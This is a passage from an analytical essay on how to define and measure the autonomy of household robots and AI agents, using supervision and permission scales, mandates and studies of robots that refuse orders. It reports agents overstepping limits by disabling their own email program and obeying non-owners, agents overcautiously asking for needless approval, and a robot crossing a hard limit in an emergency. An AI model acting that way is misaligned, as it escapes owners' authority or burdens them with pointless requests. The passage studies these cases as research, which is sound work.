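As a rule of thumb, broader goals still settle less in advance, because people who give them usually don't demand the single best plan and often accept a range of results. But this depends on the standards that come with the goal, which an owner can tighten or loosen without changing its scope.

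### Which decisions count

The argument from scope also conflicts with the premise that autonomy is a *share* of decisions, because a broader goal can give a robot more decisions to make without giving it a larger share of them. Suppose one robot makes 10 of the 12 decisions involved in carrying a cup, while another makes 50 of the 100 involved in running a kitchen. The kitchen robot makes five times as many decisions but a smaller share. According to Sanchis, Barber's model also assesses autonomy separately for each goal. By that standard, a robot that only carries a cup could be completely autonomous in that task, and a robot with a broader goal could not be more autonomous.

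Counting a robot's decisions, instead of measuring its share of them, ignores that some decisions are more important than others. A yes-or-no decision about whether to call the fire brigade contains at most 1 bit of information, less than the cup robot's choice of route and grip. Yet most people would think that an owner who trusts a robot to decide whether to call the fire brigade has given it more independence than an owner who lets it choose a grip. We could give important decisions more weight, but we can't identify them from scope alone.

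### What settles the decisions the owner leaves open

The remaining premise is that the agent determines whatever its instructor leaves open. But the engineers who designed the robot, whoever trained it, and the limits imposed by the kitchen may also determine some of what it does.

The kitchen robot's owner left 933,120 behaviours open, or 19.8 bits, but the robot could still be limited to one of them. Suppose its engineers programmed it always to start at the door and work clockwise, which fixes the order of the chores and accounts for 6.9 bits. The furniture rules out three of the six ways of doing each chore, which accounts for another 5. The last 7.9 bits are the choice among the three remaining ways of doing each chore, and the robot has learned in training to use the same one every time.

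Latitude is therefore different from the variation that remains once the robot's design is fixed. If a robot's program is deterministic, its design, its current state and what it senses together allow only one next action. The remaining variation is 0 bits for both the cup robot and the kitchen robot, and a broader instruction doesn't increase it.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, raise a similar objection to calling many current machines agents. They define agents as systems that things can be "up to", as it can be up to a cat whether it scratches the couch but not whether it sheds hair. A Mars rover does astonishing things by itself, but in their view it isn't up to the rover whether it explores or how. They extend the point to self-driving laboratories, in which an AI system generates hypotheses, designs experiments for a robotic platform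 and learns from the results. Although such a laboratory can work for a long time without human feedback and has a much broader task than cleaning a kitchen, they hold that humans still prescribe what it ends up doing.

The natural reply is that the robot determines whatever its own internal states determine. Its engineers had never seen this kitchen and knew nothing about today's spill. The robot's camera detected the spill, and its software compared the spill with the dirty pans and selected wiping up the spill. The engineers are the reason the robot has its software, much as a cook's teachers are the reason she seasons food as she does, but we don't usually say that her teachers decided how much salt to put in tonight's soup. This reply leaves open whether a selection that follows from a program can be a genuine choice.

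This reply is reasonable, but it gives scope no special role, because the cup robot's own states also determine how it grips the cup. If a decision only has to take place inside a robot to be its own, both robots make decisions. The fixed clockwise order would also count as the kitchen robot's own decision, because it is stored in the robot's memory.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil have a stricter test that avoids this last result. They require an agent's actions to be "authentic", meaning that they relate back to what it has experienced and learned as an individual. They argue that a single-celled organism fails because its reaction to light seems to depend entirely on the dispositions of its kind. In their model, an agent's accessible history, repertoire of behaviours and surroundings always influence what it does, and its actions in turn change them.

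A kitchen robot that works clockwise because every robot of its model does so would fail this test. One that checks under the window first, because it has learned that this family's children eat there, comes closer to passing, and so does a cup-carrying robot that has learned to avoid a loose handle. A broad goal may help indirectly by giving a robot more to learn from, but only if the robot remembers what it has learned. A robot that starts each morning with no record of the day before has at most a day's history to draw on, even after years of running the kitchen.

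Another response is to build in some randomness, so that the design no longer fixes what the robot does. In Sanchis's model, an agent is autonomous with regard to some ability, such as moving between computers, only if it can choose nondeterministically among several ways of using it and change its choice while running. He built a program that travelled around a network collecting the names of logged-in users. A deterministic part of the program selected a way of travelling, and a random part then kept that selection, replaced it or stopped the program. Sanchis argues that an agent with only the deterministic part would be "a simple program", while one with only the random part would behave chaotically and not be autonomous either.

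Randomness makes a robot harder to predict and therefore harder to control. If a kitchen robot picked one of its 933,120 plans at random, with equal probability, the selection would contain 19.8 bits of information that neither its owner nor its engineers had determined. It is much less clear that the robot itself would have determined the selection, since nothing about its own state would favour one plan over another.

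### Scoring a robot by how its states change

Some researchers have proposed measures of autonomy that don't refer to instructions. These measure how much of the change in a system's states over time comes from the system itself. If scope were a good guide to autonomy, we would expect the kitchen robot to score higher than the cup robot.

Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy: an information theoretic perspective*, made one of the earliest proposals, which they called tentative. They divide the world into a system and its environment. Let S be the state of the system, E the state of the environment, and n the current moment. For a system that cannot influence its environment, their measure is

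A = H(Sₙ₊₁ | E history) − H(Sₙ₊₁ | Sₙ, E history)

Here H is entropy, the average uncertainty in bits, and the vertical bar means "given". The first term is how uncertain we are about the system's next state if we know only the history of its environment. The second is how uncertain we remain once we also know the system's current state. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) explains that the measure combines self-determination with non-heteronomy, which means that the history of the environment does not determine what the agent does.

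Three invented robots show how the formula works. A kitchen robot always cleans the nearest dirt it can see and keeps no records. Its surroundings completely determine its next state, so both terms are 0 and it scores 0 bits. A cup robot repeats a fixed routine of eight equally long steps for every cup, without looking. If nothing in its surroundings reveals which step it has reached, the first term is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Its own step counter removes all that uncertainty, so the second term is 0 and the robot scores 3 bits. A third robot picks one of eight movements at random each moment. Its current state doesn't help us predict the next one, so it scores 3 − 3 = 0 bits.

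The measure therefore doesn't give high scores to pure randomness, which is an advantage over counting behaviours. But the rigid cup robot scores higher than the kitchen robot with the broad goal. A kitchen robot that remembered what it had cleaned and planned ahead could score much higher than either, because the score depends on how much the robot carries over from one moment to the next. Bertschinger (2009), in a summary of this work for the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences, reports a close relationship between autonomy and memory.

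Latitude has some bearing on freedom to choose. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* notes that the number of different actions that could occur at a given moment limits non-heteronomy. A robot that can do only one thing in given surroundings must score 0, while one that might do any of eight things can score up to 3 bits. A general instruction may raise this maximum, but the robot's internal workings determine how close its score comes to it.

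Real household robots also change their surroundings. For a system with full control over its environment, Bertschinger and colleagues use a simpler measure, the mutual information between successive states. This is the amount that knowing the current state reduces uncertainty about the next one:

A* = H(Sₙ₊₁) − H(Sₙ₊₁ | Sₙ)

Neither formula fits a robot that both reacts to a kitchen and rearranges it. Bertschinger and colleagues say that in such cases it is ambiguous whether the system or the environment caused the observed pattern. They offer a causal version that resolves the ambiguity if we know how the two interact, but it still can't separate their contributions when an effect depends on both together.

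### The same goal with different scores

In *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment* (2022), Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues applied these measures to agents that learned by trial and error. In one experiment, an agent moved around a grid of 25 squares and collected food that appeared in the corners. It earned 10 points for reaching food and lost 1 for each move. The researchers treated the corners it was heading for as its internal state. The agent's autonomy scores fell as training brought its behaviour closer to optimal, and the researchers suggest that this is because optimal behaviour is more restrictive. The agent's goal stayed the same throughout, so this resembles what happened to the kitchen robot's latitude when its owner asked for the fastest plan.

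In their other experiment, Ingel and colleagues trained agents to earn points by matching a repeating pattern of three symbols. They varied how often the pattern was hidden, training 30 agents at each of 11 settings. When the pattern was visible at least half the time, the agents' own memory accounted for only a small part of the information about their next state. When it was hidden more often, memory accounted for most of that information. All the agents had the same task, but those that could see less had to rely more on memory. By the same logic, giving a kitchen robot a better camera might make it less autonomous.

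Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, compared many such measures on small artificial networks. She used simulated evolution to produce networks that could follow a path by reading symbols that indicated where to turn, 50 for each of three versions of the task. Two versions required the networks to remember associations. Bertschinger's measure was about 1 bit for these networks and about 0 for those in the third version, which didn't require memory. The measure depended very little on how each network was built.

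The causal version's scores, by contrast, varied considerably among networks that had evolved for the same task. Albantakis concludes that if autonomy depends on underlying mechanisms, two systems with equivalent behaviour may differ widely in autonomy. If she is right, we could not determine a robot's autonomy from its instruction, or even from a complete record of its behaviour.

Albantakis also questions what the 1 bit represents. The networks had probably gathered it from their surroundings earlier, so it might disappear if the calculation included a longer history of what they had sensed. With a long enough history, the measure may capture only random noise within the system. The same problem arises with the kitchen robot that has learned where the children eat. Its habit seems to be its own if we consider only the last minute, but an effect of its surroundings if we include the last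 year. Albantakis thinks memory should still count for something, because it makes a system less dependent on what is immediately in front of it.

The kitchen robot's score could also depend on where we draw the boundary between the robot and its environment. If it stores its map on a server in another building, we have to decide whether the server is part of the robot. In *The Information Theory of Individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) propose finding such boundaries from measurements instead of assuming them. They look for groupings that carry information from the past into the future, and they allow individuals to come in degrees and to contain other individuals. By this method, the robot and its server might form one individual, or the robot might be only part of a larger individual that includes the household.

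### Prediction and control

Seth (2007), in *Measuring autonomy by multivariate autoregressive modelling*, developed a related measure called G-autonomy. It builds on Granger causality, a statistical method in which one series of measurements "causes" another to the extent that it helps predict it. To calculate G-autonomy, we predict a system's behaviour from the past states of its surroundings, then add the system's own past and see how much the prediction improves. The usual way to express such an improvement is

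G = ln(variance of the errors without its own past ÷ variance of the errors with its own past)

If adding the robot's past cuts the variance of the errors from 4 to 1, G is ln 4, or about 1.4. If the variance stays the same, G is ln 1, or 0. Seth's later paper, *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality* (2010), tested the measure on a simulation of predators and prey, in which evolutionary adaptation increased autonomy.

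This approach is more like Bertschinger's than it looks from the formulas. Barnett, Barrett and Seth show in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables* that Granger causality is equivalent to transfer entropy, an information-theoretic measure of influence, when the variables follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution.

A cup robot moving its arm smoothly towards the sink would probably have high G-autonomy, because the arm's recent positions are a good guide to its next one. A kitchen robot might score lower if it kept turning towards new spills, since its surroundings would explain more of what it did, and higher if it worked through a long plan of its own. The result would again depend on how each robot worked and what the researcher recorded. A heavy arm swinging under its own momentum could also score well, although nobody would say it was choosing anything.

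Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv measure something else, which they call empowerment. It is the greatest amount of information that an agent could send through its actions to its own sensors:

Empowerment = max I(A; S)

Here A is a sequence of actions and S is what the agent senses afterwards. I is the mutual information between them, which measures how much knowing S reduces uncertainty about A. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could distribute its choices among possible action sequences. Empowerment is 0 if nothing the agent does affects what it senses. If its actions have predictable effects and can produce eight distinguishable readings, its empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

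Actions that have the same effect on the sensors count as one. The cup robot's three routes and two grips all end with the cup in the same place, so if the sensors register only the final scene, the 2.6 bits of latitude add nothing to the robot's empowerment. If they record the whole journey, all six combinations of route and grip might count separately.

Klyubin and his co-authors calculate empowerment for an agent with "free will" (their quotation marks), meaning that it could perform any sequence of actions. The result depends on the agent's body, sensors and surroundings, but not on its goal. The cup robot and the kitchen robot have the same arm and cameras, so in the same kitchen they have the same empowerment. Their owner could reduce it by switching off the lights or locking a cupboard, but not by giving either robot a narrower instruction.

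## Supervision and permission

None of the measures in the last section depends on whether anyone is watching the robot. Roboticists usually judge autonomy by whether a machine runs without a human operator, and by that standard the two household robots have been equally autonomous so far. Suppose the kitchen robot's owner now comes back and insists on approving every chore before it starts, while the cup robot goes on working alone. The kitchen robot still has the broader goal, but it can't wipe anything until its owner approves.

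### Scales for supervision

Engineers have graded this kind of independence since at least 1978, when Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of MIT wrote a report on controlling underwater robots from a distance. Near the bottom of their ten-level scale, the computer offers options and a person decides. In the middle, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. At the top, it decides whether to do the job at all and whether to tell anyone afterwards. The level doesn't depend on the size of the job, so closing a single valve could fall anywhere on the scale.

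*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) updates the idea for AI systems that use computers. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is "designed to operate without user involvement", where the user is whoever made the request. Its five levels are named after the user's role.

| Level | User's role | Who does what | How the user keeps control |
|---|---|---|---|
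| 1 | Operator | The user plans and leads the work. The agent helps on request and may suggest actions. | The agent does nothing that the user hasn't requested or approved. |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks, often at the same time. | The user can edit the agent's plan and take over its work at any point. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and acts over long stretches and asks for the user's preferences and expertise. | The user can pause the agent and request changes, but may have no way to take over. |
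| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. | The user approves or refuses, and can say beforehand which actions need approval. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent makes every decision and finds its own way round obstacles. | The user can read a log and press an emergency off switch. |

Feng and colleagues regard an agent's level of autonomy as a choice that developers make, separate from how capable the agent is. They describe one imaginary agent five times, with the same model, tools and computer, and the same request for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 2, the user does the data analysis and leaves the agent to read reports. At level 4, the agent interrupts the user only for things like a password, and at level 5 it delivers a finished report. These examples are hypothetical, but the request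 is about as general as "keep the kitchen clean", and it fits every level on the scale.

An agent with a narrow task can also have a high level of autonomy. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent whose only tool is a calculator, but which runs continuously in the background and does large numbers of sums unsupervised. They describe it as high in autonomy but low in agency, by which they mean the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. The unattended cup robot is similar.

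*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) starts from the levels the car industry uses for self-driving vehicles. It calls the person or group that directs an agent its principal.

| Level | What the agent can do |
|---|---|
| A.0: none | It depends entirely on the principal and acts only as the principal dictates. |
| A.1: restricted | It carries out a single automated task. Other tasks take place under the principal's direct oversight. |
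| A.2: partial | It carries out a range of automated tasks, while the principal stays engaged and ready to take control. |
| A.3: intermediate | It performs most tasks independently but needs the principal's input for critical decisions. |
| A.4: high | It performs all tasks independently in certain circumstances, and the principal oversees it in others. |
| A.5: full | It performs all tasks without oversight or control. |

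From the bottom of this scale to the top, the principal does less and the agent does more kinds of task. Yet Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate agents separately on three other dimensions. Generality runs from mastery of one specific task to the whole range of human cognitive tasks. Goal complexity runs from pursuing a single goal fairly directly to breaking a goal into many subgoals and having to balance and sequence them. Efficacy is how much the agent can affect its surroundings.

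### Two robots in opposite orders

On Feng and colleagues' scale, the kitchen robot that asks before every chore belongs at level 1, even though its owner only approves. An agent that waits for approval of each action it suggests is at the lowest level, while agents at the "approver" level ask only occasionally. The robot doesn't fit level 1 perfectly, because it picks the chores it proposes, while users at that level also do the long-term planning. The cup robot is at level 4 if it calls its owner when the sink is full, or at level 5 if its owner can only watch it or switch it off.

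Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's wording supports the opposite conclusion. The kitchen robot is at A.2 because it does a range of tasks with an engaged principal, while the cup robot is at A.1 because it does a single task. But "all tasks" could mean all the tasks in the robot's own job, in which case a cup robot that carries its cup with no oversight is at A.4 or A.5.

| Scale | Kitchen robot that asks before every chore | Cup robot that works alone |
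|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 1 | 4 or 5 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, autonomy, counting kinds of task | A.2 | A.1 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, autonomy, within the robot's own job | A.2 | A.4 or A.5 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, goal complexity | Intermediate or high | Minimal or low |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, generality | A set of related tasks | One task |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel seem to use the second reading when they rate real systems. They give AlphaGo, a program that only plays the board game Go, A.3 for autonomy. ChatGPT-3.5, which could translate, give advice and write code, gets A.2. A driverless Waymo car has the highest autonomy of the four systems, at A.4, but is less general than either of the two chatbots they rate. If the number of tasks counted towards autonomy, AlphaGo could hardly outrank ChatGPT-3.5.

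Including scope in the definition therefore adds little. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel already count it under generality and goal complexity, and counting it twice makes the autonomy rating harder to interpret. They suggest, for instance, that A.1 agents may need only periodic review, because their actions are predictable and tightly constrained. But a robot whose only task is to carry pans of hot oil past children would be A.1 by the wording of the scale, and its owner would want to know whether anyone was there to stop it. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) keeps scope and autonomy apart in its survey of how researchers evaluate agents, listing autonomy, the capacity to operate without external guidance, separately from goal-directed behaviour.

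The top level of goal complexity has a similar problem. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel reserve it for agents that can both "interpret underspecified objectives" and generate their own goal structures without limit. The kitchen robot interprets an underspecified objective when it works out what "clean" requires, but that gives us no reason to think it could generate its own goals.

The scope of an instruction affects supervision indirectly. Roboticists often also require an autonomous machine to run for a long time without an operator. A cup robot finishes in two minutes, but a kitchen robot left alone could run for a week, and far more could happen in that time that its owner would have wanted to stop. A broad goal makes long unsupervised stretches possible, but the owner still has to decide whether to allow them.

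Supervision is also harder to measure than to define. Feng and colleagues propose a test in which the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it fails, a standby user helps a little more in each round until it passes, and the tester works out the agent's level from the help it needed. A kitchen robot that waits for permission would stall in the first round. In the next round the user starts giving approvals, which counts as level 4 involvement in the test, and the robot might then pass. A robot that asks about everything could therefore get the same level as one that rarely asks, unless the tester also counts the requests. Users may also misunderstand their role. Lassiter and Bent cite research by Shome and colleagues in which some users of AI agents were mistaken about when they needed to take over.

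### Capability and permission

An owner can watch a robot or restrict what it does, and can do either without the other. For example, the rule "Never open the medicine cabinet" still applies when the owner is at work. Permission therefore has to be considered separately from supervision, and also from ability, since the robot may be able to open the cabinet.

In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a framework they developed at the oil company ExxonMobil for deciding how much freedom to give AI agents. They point out that human organisations routinely separate capability from permission. For example, an employee may be fully able to do a job alone and still need a manager's approval.

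The capability scale has five levels. A system at C1 returns a result only when someone calls on it, as a pattern-recognition model does. At C2 it can help people make decisions, and at C3 it can plan and use tools to complete a task that a person has defined. A C4 system can work out the tasks for itself from a goal, and a C5 system can run an entire operation.

The permission scale also has five levels, with informal names for the human role. At A1, "hands on", a person calls on the agent for each small task. At A2, "instructions on", the agent only gives advice. At A3, "eyes on", it acts under supervision, and its actions must be approved, be reversible or come with a way to limit the damage. At A4, "mind on", people set the goals and limits beforehand but don't approve individual steps. At A5, "mind off", they set only general policies.

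Reviewers first assess what the system can do, which sets the highest level they may allow. They then ask whether the risk at that level is acceptable, and move down until it is. If it isn't acceptable even at A1, the developers have to redesign the system.

Zheng and colleagues applied this framework to two systems. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It can break a request such as "find and fix data gaps" into steps and is capable of C4, but the company runs it at A3 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It is capable of C3 but may only give advice, because nobody can undo a wrong decision about equipment once the equipment is down a well. Zheng and colleagues don't compare how either system performed at different levels, so these cases illustrate the framework but don't show that it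 leads to the right level.

The two household robots have the same software and therefore the same capability, perhaps C4. Their owner could allow the cup robot to work unsupervised and require the kitchen robot to get approval. However, Zheng and colleagues also attach a scope to each permission level, from a local task at A1 to a whole organisation at A5. The unsupervised cup robot therefore belongs at A1 based on the size of its task, but at A4 based on its lack of supervision.

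### Who can withdraw the robot's authority

Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, goes further and makes authority the only test of autonomy. An agent is autonomous only if nobody retains authority over the pursuit of its goals, regardless of where the goals came from, who owns the hardware or how long the agent can run by itself. An agent is delegated if it has a "mandate", a person's revocable authorisation of what it may do on their behalf. For Ferreira, a driverless car is delegated if its owner sets the destination and can override the trip, while a program that plays games against itself is autonomous.

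Both household robots are therefore delegated, no matter how broad their instructions are or how long their owner stays out. The unattended cup robot can reach the highest level on Feng and colleagues' scale, but it isn't autonomous at all on Ferreira's.

Ferreira does find a difference between the two robots in how their actions begin. He calls an action commanded if it serves an instruction to act now, as the cup robot's trip to the sink does. A standing rule "authorizes but does not command". When the kitchen robot notices a spill on Tuesday and wipes it up, nobody has just told it to. Ferreira would call the wiping proactive if the robot had weighed up whether the situation called for action, but not if a fixed trigger, like a thermostat's, had set it off. This accounts for what the visitor noticed on seeing the robot wipe a counter that nobody had ordered it to wipe. It also leaves the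 owner's authority intact, since a robot can act proactively while staying entirely within its mandate.

Under this definition, if the owner formally gave up all authority over the kitchen robot and nobody else acquired any, the robot would become autonomous, even though it would go on wiping the same counters with the same software. Ferreira could accept this, because he mainly wants to establish who must answer for an agent's behaviour, and that would have changed. But the change is in people's rights over the robot and does not affect how the robot selects its actions. Similarly, a lawyer acts under a mandate that the client can withdraw at any time, and we don't conclude that the lawyer makes no choices. Ferreira's paper is theoretical and reports no tests of a working system.

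### The papers on the counter

Suppose the owner has told the robot to keep the kitchen clean and has left a heap of papers on the counter. The robot is able to throw them out, which would make the kitchen cleaner, but the owner has never mentioned papers.

An instruction gives some permission by itself, because people who ask for a result normally accept the usual means to it. Nobody grants separate permission to use a sponge or throw away an empty milk carton, and a robot that waited for such permission would be useless. We still need to know how far the permission extends.

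Permission to clean the kitchen can't cover everything that would make it cleaner, or the robot could also throw out the plates. The carton and the papers may clutter the counter equally, but they differ in their value to the owner and in how hard they would be to get back. The robot therefore can't work out from the goal alone which of the two it may throw away, and needs to know something about the owner.

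Ferreira holds that an instruction doesn't widen a mandate. He also proposes a rule for choosing among permitted actions, which penalises an agent for doing more than the task requires. If b and b′ are two such actions, the rule is

If sat(b) ≥ m, sat(b′) ≥ m and c(b) ≤ c(b′), then V(b) ≥ V(b′)

Here, *sat* is how well an action satisfies the request, *m* is the level that counts as good enough, and *V* is the value the agent assigns to the action. The action's footprint, *c*, includes the changes it makes, the resources it uses and how hard it is to reverse. Suppose 0.7 is good enough, a bare counter scores 1.0 for satisfaction, and a counter with the papers in a neat stack scores 0.8. Throwing the papers out has a footprint of 9 and stacking them has a footprint of 1. Both actions are good enough, so the robot should stack the papers because that has the smaller footprint.

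The rule protects the papers only because the owner's standards are fairly low. If the owner insists on 0.9, stacking is no longer good enough, and the rule gives the robot no reason to avoid the bin. The robot then needs a prohibition. In Ferreira's model, an agent rules out whatever its mandate forbids before it compares the remaining options, and waiting is always among them. A robot that may not discard papers could ask what to do or leave the counter untidy until the owner came home.

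But the owner never stated the prohibition, so the robot has to infer it. Crangle and colleagues found that ordinary commands contain unstated conditions like this one. Ferreira accepts that an agent may make mistakes when it translates what a person authorised into its own intentions and rules. Asking the owner helps, as long as the robot doesn't ask too often. Feng and colleagues worry that users who lose interest will approve requests without reading them, and an owner who is asked about every receipt may soon approve the tax return in the same way. They also concede that an agent may struggle to tell which actions are consequential enough to ask about.

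Reversibility is a useful guide in such cases, though an action that is reversible now may not be later. Shredding papers is irreversible immediately, while papers put in the recycling box are recoverable until the lorry comes on Thursday.

The robot also has to know who is entitled to give permission. If a visitor leaves a note on the heap saying "throw all this away", Ferreira would have the robot treat the note as evidence about the papers and not as a command, because the visitor has no authority over the robot.

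What a robot is permitted to do does not depend on how general its instruction is. The narrow instruction "throw out the papers on the counter" permits the robot to discard those papers, while "keep the kitchen clean" does not. A robot told to "carry this cup to the sink" may also have to decide what it is permitted to do with the papers if they have slid into the sink. A general instruction makes such decisions more frequent because the robot encounters more things that belong to somebody, but it does not necessarily give the robot wider permission.

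### A robot that refused orders

Permission limits what a robot may do in pursuit of its goal. A robot could also use its goal as a reason to refuse an order. *Dynamic Robot Autonomy* (Schermerhorn and Scheutz, 2009) tested whether people would accept this. The paper distinguishes a robot whose orders leave the exact steps open from one that can decide whether to follow an order at all. The kitchen robot is so far the first kind, and a broader order wouldn't let it decide whether to obey.

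Ten students at Indiana University each led a simulated robot, shown on a large screen, that they believed was a real one in another room. In the story, the student and robot were a team surveying rocks on a planet. The student searched a room for boxes of a certain colour and solved the multiplication problems inside, which stood for measuring the rocks. The robot had to find a spot with a good signal and transmit the results within four minutes, or the run failed. The student directed it by voice, and a hidden assistant typed in the words so that speech-recognition errors wouldn't look like disobedience.

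Each student did three runs with a robot that acted only on command and three with a robot that could act by itself. Half the design was a matter of timing. The second robot had three goals, which were to obey commands, to find a good spot and to transmit the data. It compared them by the formula

priority = importance × urgency

where importance is the expected benefit of the goal minus its costs. The urgency of obeying stayed the same, but the urgency of the other two goals rose as time ran out. After 150 seconds the robot would start looking for a good spot by itself, and after 195 seconds it would start the transmission. If the student ordered it to do something else, it might answer that it couldn't stop right now and explain why.

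With the robot that could act by itself, the students transmitted successfully in an average of 2.6 of the three runs, compared with 0.8 with the other robot. They also gave it fewer commands (54.4 against 79.9). They completed 6.4 multiplications with each robot and got slightly more right with the one that could act by itself (4.5 against 3.5), but the group was so small that this difference could easily be due to chance.

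Nine of the ten students gave orders that the robot refused. Even so, they rated the two robots almost the same for disobedience, at 4.6 and 4.7 on a nine-point scale. They rated the independent robot higher than the other for appearing to make its own decisions (7.8 against 3.8) and for acting like a member of the team (7.0 against 3.5).

The improvement cannot be credited to disobedience alone, because the independent robot differed from the other in both taking the initiative and refusing orders. A robot that began transmitting by itself but obeyed every order might have done nearly as well. The independent robot's initiative was also always helpful, and Schermerhorn and Scheutz left for later work how people would react to a robot that was wrong to refuse orders.

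The experiment separates scope from independence more cleanly than most. The mission was the same in both conditions, which differed only in whether an order from the team leader always took precedence. The robot remained under human control even when it refused the student's order, because the researchers had set the priorities that made it refuse.

### When refusal is justified

In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, Mirsky (2025) argues that some robots ought to refuse orders. Her model is the guide dog, which trainers teach to obey its handler but to stay put if told to cross in front of a car. One objection is that a machine can't really disobey because its developers programmed the behaviour. Mirsky replies that the machine is disobeying its user. A guide dog that refuses a command is likewise disobeying its handler, even though its trainers taught it to refuse.

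She sets out five steps, from earlier work with Peter Stone, for a robot that might have to refuse an instruction. Suppose the owner tells the kitchen robot to pour vinegar into a sink that already contains bleach, which would release a poisonous gas. The robot first needs a standing objective, such as keeping the family safe. It then identifies what the owner wants at the moment, a clean drain, and infers the plan, which is to mix the two liquids and scrub. Next it checks the plan against both objectives and finds that it would endanger the family. Finally it refuses only if it has to, and otherwise mediates, perhaps by suggesting that the owner rinse out the bleach first, because mediating can often preserve the owner's goal.

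The cup robot could go through the same steps if a toddler sat down in its path. A robot given a narrow instruction can still have a standing objective that takes priority over that instruction.

What counts as disobedience depends on the robot's autonomy, which Mirsky grades from 0 to 5. At level 1, a system that only supports a person's work might correct a serious error after the user has dismissed its suggested correction. At level 2, a robot vacuum might refuse to continue because a small animal is in the way. At level 3, a surgical robot might pause a surgeon's stitching when it detects unexpected bleeding. At level 4, the robot acts freely within limits, so disobedience means breaking a limit. Mirsky's example is a warehouse robot that leaves its fenced area to carry explosives away from a fire. At level 5, the robot has no orders or limits, and it could disobey only by rejecting its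 whole mission.

Ferreira would have to call the warehouse robot's escape a violation. He treats hard limits as absolute, so an agent must not select a forbidden action even when it is the best one available. Mirsky's view is supported by the fact that the people who put up the fence would surely want the explosives out. But a robot that can decide to cross the fence in an emergency can also cross it when it wrongly believes there is one, which favours Ferreira's view. Mirsky recognises the danger and notes that people could exploit a capacity for disobedience to get a system to override its own safeguards. She would start with cases where the robot and its team share all their objectives, the limits are clear and human designers keep ultimate control. Under those conditions the disagreement shrinks, since designers who foresee the fire can write an exception into the limit.

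Deciding which orders are bad enough to refuse raises some of the same difficulty. A car approaching a crossing is an easy case. An owner's plan to fry everything in butter conflicts with a standing objective of keeping the family healthy, but few people would want the robot to intervene. The robot follows the five steps to look for a conflict, but the steps don't specify how serious the conflict has to be.

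### How current agents handle their limits

Recent AI agents don't always keep to what people have authorised. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six AI agents with unusually wide permissions on isolated cloud machines for two weeks. Each agent had an owner, an email account, a memory that lasted between conversations and unrestricted use of its machine's command line, and could edit its own operating instructions. Twenty researchers interacted with the agents, and many tried to make them fail.

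The agents also had two ways to act without a prompt. A background check woke each one every 30 minutes by default to see whether anything needed attention, and scheduled tasks could run at set times. An agent with a long-term goal could have written itself a list of steps and worked through them, but the agents rarely did this. They tended to ask their owners for detailed instructions, in one case even after the owner had told the agent to act autonomously. Software faults may partly explain this, because scheduled tasks often failed to run. But even after fixing the setup, Shapira and colleagues did not see agents work independently in this way unless someone explicitly asked them to.

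Yet the same group of agents sometimes went much too far. One had a secret to protect and no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its email program without properly checking that the secret was gone. Others followed instructions from people who were not their owners. Because the researchers were looking for failures, the study shows that these things can happen but not how often they would in ordinary use.

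Shapira and colleagues, who include Mirsky, place the agents at level 2 of her scale. The agents could carry out defined subtasks by themselves, but couldn't reliably recognise when a task was beyond them and hand it back, as level 3 requires. An agent with this weakness will ask its owner unnecessary questions and also act without asking when it should have checked. For example, a kitchen robot might ask before wiping up each crumb but shred the papers without asking.

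## Whose goals the robot pursues

If independence means having goals of one's own, giving the kitchen robot more freedom does not make it independent. Its owner could give it every permission in the house, stop supervising it and let it refuse orders, and it would still be working towards a clean kitchen because somebody else wanted one.

### Executive and motivational autonomy

*Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (Castelfranchi, 1995) treats autonomy as a relation. An agent can be autonomous from its environment, so that stimuli don't simply trigger its behaviour, and from other agents. Castelfranchi divides autonomy from other agents into executive and motivational autonomy. Executive autonomy is independence in choosing the means to a goal that someone else has set, as when a drone picks its own route to its operator's coordinates. Motivational autonomy is independence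 in having or choosing the goals themselves.

In a later commentary for *Cognitive Architectures and Autonomy*, a collection edited by Duch, Tan and Franklin (2012), Castelfranchi describes a system with goal autonomy as "guided by its own internal motives". A system that merely executes orders has only some freedom over when and by what means it acts. "Keep the kitchen clean" gives a robot more of this freedom than "carry this cup to the sink" does. By this standard, the general instruction gives the kitchen robot more executive autonomy but no motivational autonomy.

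But a goal of one's own can't be a goal that came from nowhere. Castelfranchi (2011), in *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, lists several origins. Evolution or a designer may build a goal in, or someone may impose it from outside. An agent may also learn a goal, work it out as a means to something else, or adopt it from another agent. Adoption differs from imposition because the agent could have declined and needs some motive for accepting. In words, his definition is roughly this:

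x adopts y's goal = x has the goal because, and for as long as, x believes that y has it

The motive for serving someone else's goals can be altruistic, cooperative or entirely selfish. Castelfranchi quotes Adam Smith's remark that we owe our dinner to the self-interest of the butcher, the brewer and the baker. A baker who works all night to make the bread people want serves their goals for his own reasons, without losing any autonomy.

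If the kitchen robot's owner told it that she now preferred a mess, a robot that had adopted her goal would stop cleaning, while one with the goal fixed in its software would continue. But stopping wouldn't prove that the robot had adopted her goal, because engineers could program it to stop too. The robot would also need a motive for serving her, as a paid cleaner has, and nothing described so far gives the kitchen robot one.

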